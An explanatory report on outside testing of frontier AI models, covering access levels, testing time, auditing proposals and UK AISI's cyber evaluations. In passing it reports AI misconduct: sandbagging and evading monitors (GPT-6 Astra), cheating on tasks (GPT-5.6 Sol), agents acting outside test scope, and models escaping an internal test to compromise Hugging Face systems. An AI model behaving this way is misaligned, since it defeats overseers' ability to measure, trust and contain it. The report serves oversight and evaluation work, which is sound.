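# Independent testing of frontier AI models across borders, and what it does for protection against cyber attacks

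## What an outside check of an AI model is, and why it needs access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the best. Many are closed, which means they run only on terms set by the developer, the company that trained them. A customer sends in text and gets text back. The developer therefore also decides who can examine the model.

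An outside check is an assessment by someone who did not build the model. It is usually an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Much of the argument about outside checks now concerns cyber security. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it. In 2026, companies and governments restricted who may use the models that are best at finding these flaws. Restrictions that keep out criminals can also keep out the people who would check the developer's claims.

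### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves and publish results in a "system card", a document that describes a model's behaviour and risks. Britain and the United States also have government testing bodies. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has been building an evaluation team since November 2023. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models the public had never used, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

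Private evaluators also test models. METR measures how well AI systems handle software tasks, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and the security firm Irregular assessed the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5. Academics and independent researchers test models too, mostly with the access any customer can buy. Unlike the institutes, they risk being sued or losing their accounts, because probing a model's safeguards can look a lot like abusing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals for "safe harbour" agreements, which would protect good-faith testers from both risks.

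### Why the developer's own report does not settle the matter

The company that trained a model knows it better than anyone else, but it also sells the model. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict, because the people who must judge whether a system is too risky to release work for a firm that is competing on capability, speed and market position. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. The developer also picks the tests, and readers of a system card cannot tell which tests the company left out or whether it softened a bad result. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what heavy reliance on self-certification can lead to.

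Even an entirely honest developer would lack some of the relevant knowledge, because it is secret. Judging whether a model would help a hostile group is easier for testers who know what that group can already do, and intelligence services hold that kind of information. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, describes access to such information as a particular advantage of state testers. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, with experts from across the American government.

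There is some evidence that outside testers find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the user's session and impersonated them on other websites. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but after further work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI, working on safeguards against biological misuse, submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This is OpenAI's own account and is flattering to everyone involved, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

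Outside assessors have interests too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. The contract excerpts it includes also require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and accuracy, and readers have to trust that it goes no further. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, that the two have no other significant business together, that no reward depend on the findings, and that the evaluator keep full editorial control. OpenAI's payment rule fits the condition on rewards, but its approval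 clause fits much less well with editorial control. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also asked for time to fix findings before publication. This is a normal request in security work, though it gives the developer some say over timing.

Private evaluators also face suspicion for reasons other than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the work under public supervision, roughly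 as in financial auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Several of them work at organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they too have a stake in the outcome.

### What there is to check

Testing for hacking ability shows why one kind of access is not enough. A commercial model will probably refuse a request to break into a company's network, but that refusal is evidence about its safeguards, not about whether it could have done the job. To measure capability, a tester needs a version with the safeguards off or much reduced, such as a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request. NIST's announcement says that developers frequently supply CAISI with such versions. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, says that the institute, as a trusted partner, can switch off the developers'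 cyber filters, which no customer can do.

To test the safeguards, by contrast, the tester needs the version that customers get, with every filter running, because that is what an attacker will face. It still helps to give testers some privileges that no real attacker has. In the biological work, OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let UK AISI read the reasoning of the company's monitoring models. This let the testers find weak points faster, but some of those weak points would have been much harder for an ordinary criminal to find.

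Behaviour is separate from both. The tester wants to know what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives, cheats at its task or goes beyond its limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats these propensities as something to assess alongside capability, since the likelihood of harm depends on whether a system uses its abilities. Final answers can mislead the tester, because a model may do badly on purpose when it detects a test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and from the answers alone it looks the same as a lack of ability. For that reason OpenAI gave several outside groups access to GPT-5's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

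Many of the developer's written claims concern the company more than the model. Checking a claim such as "We monitor the AI agents that our staff use" takes documents, interviews and a look at the live systems, because chatting with the model cannot confirm it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first check of this kind. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

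A good score on one of these checks does not carry over to another. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, illustrates this with three measures: a model's knowledge, its resistance to attempted misuse, and the harmfulness of its answers when it does answer. A model can contain hazardous information but refuse to share it, or refuse nearly every request but give usable help with the few it accepts. The measures have different units, so adding them into one safety score would be meaningless. Readers therefore learn little from being told only that a model "passed safety testing".

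### What access consists of

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the tester see the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing an input. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting a tester train the model further without seeing inside it.

Researchers were already debating how much access an audit needs in 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum and describes its advantages: a tester can question the system repeatedly, and the answers reflect how it would behave in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. In practice,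 most outside testers had only black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, deeper access to model internals remained highly limited.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download the weights and examine them without the developer's permission. UK AISI notes that some safety research depends on this, but also that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can never take back copies that have been downloaded.

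A tester of a closed model also has to ask which version is being tested. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Pre-release access, meaning use of a model before customers get it, is often access to a checkpoint, and the released model may differ from it. Companies also keep changing the product after release, often without inviting the testers back. Testing can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to work inside developers when it wrote this, but its point about timing holds regardless.

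The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. UK AISI's early paper lists the usual methods: better-worded instructions, different settings, further training, ways around the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Scaffolding has changed this work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with a question and an answer. A model that fails a question-and-answer test may do much better when it can run programs and correct its own mistakes.

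Test results also depend on computing power. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. UK AISI has published estimates of how long a hacking task models could complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that, according to UK AISI's researchers, removing the cap would push success rates too high for the estimates to be reliable. The limits they measured were therefore partly due to the cap.

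In an early paper, UK AISI allowed a few days for a light automated round of testing, one to two weeks for a standard round with manual work, and several weeks for a deep one with human experts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time.

### Ten failures in a row

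Why a few days can be too short is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model succeeds at some attack 10% of the time. One attempt then fails with probability 0.9, and if the attempts are independent, ten in a row all fail with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a tester who tries ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no successes and wrongly recording that the model cannot do it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 attempts, or 299 if the model succeeds only one time in a hundred.

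After ten straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker if a failed attempt takes few resources and nobody notices it.

Real tests produce rates like these. In July 2026 UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took actions outside the scope of the test. Had the institute stopped at ten runs, it would have had roughly a 43% chance of seeing none of this. (That treats all the runs as alike. They were not, since the rate differed between models.)

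Repeating a test only corrects for bad luck. If the tester has given the model the wrong tools, or the task contains an error, every attempt has the same defect, and a thousand failures are no stronger evidence than ten. A failed test therefore does not prove that the model lacks the ability. *The Singapore Consensus* states more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. UK AISI thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

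A model's success in a test is firmer evidence than a failure, but it also applies only to the conditions of the test. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms in the simulated networks.

### Why borders matter

Suppose a tester in London is examining a model made by a developer in California, and the model can find a flaw in software used by a hospital in Poland. The hospital has the most to lose of the three but the least say in whether the test happens. American law affects whether the developer may let a foreigner use the model, and British law governs what the tester may do with it. Polish and European law sets the hospital's duties, and may also bind the developer if it sells there.

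The legal basis for outside testing also varies by place. OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. Charnock and colleagues describe some firmer rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a California law requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these gives a tester in one country a general right to examine a model in another.

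Governments have started working on common methods. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had met in Seoul to work on shared best practice. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* envisages national institutes that recognise each other's evidence. A country without the access to run a test itself could then use another institute's results, if it trusts that institute.

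Any such arrangement raises two questions, whether outsiders can check the model and whether their checking makes anyone's systems safer. UK AISI's work with developers has two matching aims, to inform governments about the risks and to help the companies strengthen their security. Being able to check a model does not guarantee safer systems. When CAISI reported the holes in ChatGPT Agent, the company that received the report also owned the code and could act within a day. Fixing a flaw in the hospital's software takes longer, because the software's maker has to write a patch, the update that removes the flaw, and the hospital then has to install it. The tester controls neither step, and both have to happen before an attacker exploits the flaw. UK AISI works with bodies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses, but the businesses have to act on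 that advice themselves.

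## How much access testers get, and proposals for common standards

Outside testers typically get between a few days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release, judging by published figures. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures from system cards and testers' own reports for models up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. Many models are missing because nobody disclosed how long their testers had.

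| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
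| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testers have not been getting more time as models become more capable. Testers worked on GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its launch in 2024 (miclchen inferred this from OpenAI's dates), while UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model.

The time spent testing can also be shorter than the period of access. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included "at least 2–3 days" of attempts to break the model. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

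The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared eight developers in 2025, partly using their survey answers. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks, and Google DeepMind's longest was between three and five. Both switched off safety filters for some testers, and OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only model. Google did not name its testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports. The institute found no information on external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

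The most generous terms are also hard to confirm. xAI reported giving testers a helpful-only model for more than five weeks but did not name the testers, so the claim cannot be checked with them. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported no limits on the number of queries and let testers publish without its approval after release. It named one tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry.

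### What testers may publish, and what they can conclude

OpenAI told the institute that evaluators may publish freely if they test the released model independently. Work done before release falls under a non-disclosure agreement and needs the company's approval. METR (2026) described this process for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

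The Sol report does not give the length of the testing, but it does list what OpenAI supplied: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails), the model's raw chain of thought, a technical guide for outside assessors, and answers to METR's questionnaire. Even with all this, METR could not get a firm measurement. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, mostly by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts the cheating:

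- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If it counts as success, the figure is above 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.
- If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's outside check on this question therefore relied partly on the developer's own tests.

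Seeing a model's reasoning helps testers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's chain of thought detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This method has since become less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on purpose without being caught, although in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI calls for methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

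### Three levels of access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the general case against relying on black-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, more bluntly compared most black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. But "deeper access" can mean many things, which makes it hard to put in a contract. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, from January 2026, offers a common vocabulary that treats access to the model, information about the model, and time as three separate dimensions.

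It divides access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box, following Casper and colleagues. Black-box access can include several checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought, and a switch for the safety filters. A tester can use these to find dangerous capabilities, unsafe tendencies and ways around the safeguards. But no tester can try more than a tiny share of possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

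Grey-box access opens part of the system. The tester may train the model further on chosen data, see how the filters respond, and read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities help with the sampling problem in the previous section. Suppose that a model gives a certain one-word answer 1% of the time. A tester who can only read outputs needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, whereas a tester who can read the probabilities sees the 1% after a single query. For a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

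P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This helps less with long hacking tasks, because a model can succeed through too many different sequences of actions for anyone to add up their probabilities.

A tester with white-box access can read and change the model's activations, use gradients (which show how small changes inside the model affect its output), and train the model towards goals the tester chooses. On open-weight models, these methods have exposed harmful behaviour that questioning missed, and they can help detect sandbagging. But as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model, so their value there is inferred from work on open-weight models.

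The information dimension covers training data, how the product is set up, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For test results, the least a developer can offer is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once told METR, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A more open developer describes its methods and margins of error, and the most open hands over full reports and transcripts.

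The paper estimates that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer test period, the developer may change the model so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

The paper combines these dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes the level before it.

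| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and a filter switch | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Further training, token probabilities, filter responses | Detailed test methods and settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
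| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training goals, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

A developer cannot make up for too little of one dimension of access by providing more of another. Complete documentation will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can find, and a tester with three days does not have time to read all the documentation. According to the paper, developers can reach AL2 today with ordinary technical and legal protections.

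### What the European code expects

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer that signs the code must ensure that qualified independent outsiders assess its model for systemic risk, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission.

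The second exception makes the supply of testers legally important. If few qualified evaluators exist and they are all busy, a developer can try to hire one, fail, and still comply with the rule.

The code calls for "appropriate" access and names three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. *Expanding External Access* matches these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively and treats AL1 as the minimum for signatories. The researchers acknowledge that others may read the code differently. Their interpretation may be lenient, because the institute's summary of the code lists activations and gradients among its examples of adequate access, but the three-level scheme reserves both for AL3.

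The code is more specific about time, and gives at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. None of the testing periods in the first table is that long, though some of the tests predate the code, which dates from July 2025. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received a checkpoint four weeks before release, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks. The paper found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI's answer of more than five weeks contradicts this, but no tester is named, so the conflict can't be resolved.

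Testers usually get less time than AL1 calls for, even when their access to the model meets or exceeds that level. When OpenAI and Anthropic had UK AISI and CAISI test their safeguards, for example, the companies supplied details of filter design and filter scores, which belong to AL2. For a typical release, a longer test might help more than access to activations that testers don't have time to study.

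### Auditing the company as well as the model

An accurate test of a model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company that made it. The tested product may be well protected while staff use a more capable version with wider permissions, or the developer may loosen a filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors", and to avoid them they propose auditing the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Auditors would use incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs, staff interviews, and records of computing power, which could reveal a training run that the company had not mentioned.

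The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit deserves. They differ from the AL levels, which describe what a tester may use.

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditors have black-box access and a few internal documents, and otherwise rely largely on what the company tells them. They can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditors get grey-box access, interview staff in several departments, rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy practice and selective reporting, though the auditors still assume nobody is actively deceiving them.

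At AAL-3, testers work with a company for years, with white-box access to every model and authority to look into anything. AAL-4 is meant to detect deception by a company with ample resources and a strong motive to cheat. It would involve unannounced inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control, and they suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. It is the only level designed for readers who assume the company would cheat if it could, which is roughly how a rival government would read a report on a foreign developer.

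They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. AAL-2 requires testers to look beyond a single product, as this pilot did, but access to raw chains of thought still counts as black-box access.

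Auditors are also far from free to investigate whatever they choose. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

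### The developers' view

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessment as a tool that frontier developers may use where it seems helpful. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning, apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, or add expertise that the company lacks, for instance on biological weapons. The developer decides when to bring them in and how deep the assessment goes, and gives them only the information they need.

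A reasonable argument for flexibility is that a small update does not need a months-long audit, and both proposals above also scale the work to the risk. The forum also acknowledges the limits of outside work. For example, it notes that documents describe how safeguards should operate, which may differ from how they do operate. But its list of what assessors need is shorter. It suggests that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", whereas the January 2026 scheme includes helpful-only models in its minimum level.

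The main disagreement is over who gets to choose the assessor and the depth of the assessment. A developer that makes both choices can pick, in good faith, the tests it finds most useful and still leave out the ones outsiders most need. MINT Research reports a version of this argument from Apollo Research. Apollo says developers already investigate failures that make their products worse, which their own engineers are best placed to fix, but have the least reason to examine the cases where an outsider would add the most.

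Apollo and the forum also disagree about when models should be tested. The forum wants open-ended assessments to use models that are ready for release or already released, so that the findings do not merely reflect "development artifacts". Apollo wants outsiders to examine earlier versions, because worrying behaviour may appear partway through training and then become hidden. It proposes three tiers of access: intermediate checkpoints, then the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks, and finally a review of how the developer reacted to warning signs.

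Apollo has some evidence that test results depend on which checkpoint is tested. It took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, trained them further, and studied the results. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This is a single scenario in an artificial setup, but a tester who saw only one of those checkpoints would have reported very different behavior depending on which one it was.

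### Leaks, cost and dependence

Developers worry most that deeper access will lead to leaks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The usual protections are non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of everything the tester does, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Testers can also limit the risk. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

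Testers also need to keep their questions secret. When they send questions through the developer's interface, the developer can read them and could train its next model to do well on them. In August 2026, a group that included Google, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing institute led by Brundage, published a way to protect both sides. As MINT Research explains, the test runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts data while processing it. Both sides approve the code in advance, and the hardware produces evidence that the approved code is running. The encrypted questions and the model's weights then enter the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the results of its run. The Singapore institute used its own private questions in a separate evaluation, so a government body tested a foreign company's model without showing the company its questions or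 receiving the weights.

The pilot is a good answer to the argument that confidentiality makes independent testing impossible, but it has limits. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small enough to fit on a single chip. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the evidence about what was running, so the testers still had to trust Google to some extent. The group published no safety score. An enclave of this kind is also much better suited to protecting a fixed set of questions than to supporting weeks of improvised attacks by human experts.

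Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though all these figures are very uncertain. The Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits from 2028 applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, an AAL-1 audit would cost at most about 0.12% of revenue, and a $1 million audit 0.2%. Delay and staff time may matter more to a company in a hurry to release a model. The team behind the enclave pilot reported that encryption added less than 5% to the computing work, citing Nvidia's measurements for the type of chip it used. The team attributed most of the expense to legal agreements and code review.

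The shortage of auditors is harder to dismiss, because the forum and the advocates of auditing agree that few organisations can do this work. One organisation, METR, tests models for several leading developers, partners with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme, partnerships between large accounting firms and AI specialists, and extra training for academics and graduate students. They also warn that rapidly growing demand could encourage auditors to cut corners. The field has about a year to grow before the Illinois deadline.

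Another problem is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Financial auditing offers many warnings, such as Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop major frauds. Brundage and colleagues would ban payment that depends on results, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors, and set up a non-profit body to inspect the auditors under government-approved standards.

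Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees, but this safeguard fits the AI industry badly. If a firm audited only the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, for equal fees, each would supply 12.5% of its income, which is over the stricter limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other kinds of clients.

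Some testers avoid the problem by refusing the money. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. AVERI refuses money from frontier developers and their executives. But both accept free use of the companies' models and need the companies' goodwill to get access. Brundage has proposed that the industry pay into a common fund, or that companies pay for audits but not select the auditor. The second idea would deal with more of the problem, because a tester who fears losing access has a reason to go easy on a developer even if the developer isn't paying. A legal duty to undergo audits helps only partly if the developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

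### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer, only an ordinary account under terms of service written to stop misuse. Brundage and colleagues report that fear of a lawsuit or a closed account discourages researchers from testing models and from publishing what they find.

They recommend a safe harbour that would legally protect good-faith testing from a company's claims and technically protect researchers from having their accounts closed for it. To qualify, researchers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive data. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

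Developers could do much of this without waiting for legislation. Software companies already publish policies that tell outsiders how to report a vulnerability, and AI developers could do the same for a wider range of harms. Such a policy would state what testing the company permits, give a channel for reports, and promise not to retaliate. OpenAI already permits people to publish independent tests of its released models, but that permission does not by itself protect them while they are testing.

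Access is much less of a problem with open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's past evaluations. The only ones marked as having no company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families whose developers have released many of their weights.

For closed models, a safe harbour protects only people who already have access. If a developer offers its best hacking model only to approved organisations, a promise not to close researchers' accounts doesn't help an independent researcher who can't get one.

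## Britain's hacking tests, from Mythos Preview to the Zero Energy network

UK AISI is one of the few outside testers with access to such models, and it can run them with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had for four days shortly before launch. It has specialist staff and purpose-built test networks, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which can turn test results into advice for British organisations. If defenders can learn anything from outside testing that they would not learn from the developer, they should be able to learn it from UK AISI's tests.

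### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

UK AISI measures hacking ability in two ways. The simpler one is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to get a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each task tests one skill. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it used 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI describes the apprentice tier as work for someone with less than a year of experience, and the expert tier as work that typically requires ten or more years of experience. Models reached the apprentice tier in 2023 and began completing expert tasks in 2025.

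To take over a real company's network, an attacker must use many such skills in sequence, across many machines. UK AISI tests whether models can do this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack without harming anyone. "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company network, with a route planted for the attacker to find. A full attack has 32 steps, from the first look around to complete control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

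Counting steps gives the institute more information than a pass or a fail, because two models that fail can differ in how far they got. It also makes a range expensive to design. UK AISI credits the security firm SpecterOps with designing and building its earlier ranges, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. So another country's institute could buy much of this equipment, but it would still need a developer's permission to use the model.

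### Mythos Preview in April and May

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results soon afterwards in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

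Mythos Preview's results varied widely between runs, and most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. The other seven account for about 124, or about 18 each, which is not much higher than Opus 4.6's average.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%.

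Mythos Preview failed on the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT section, so UK AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

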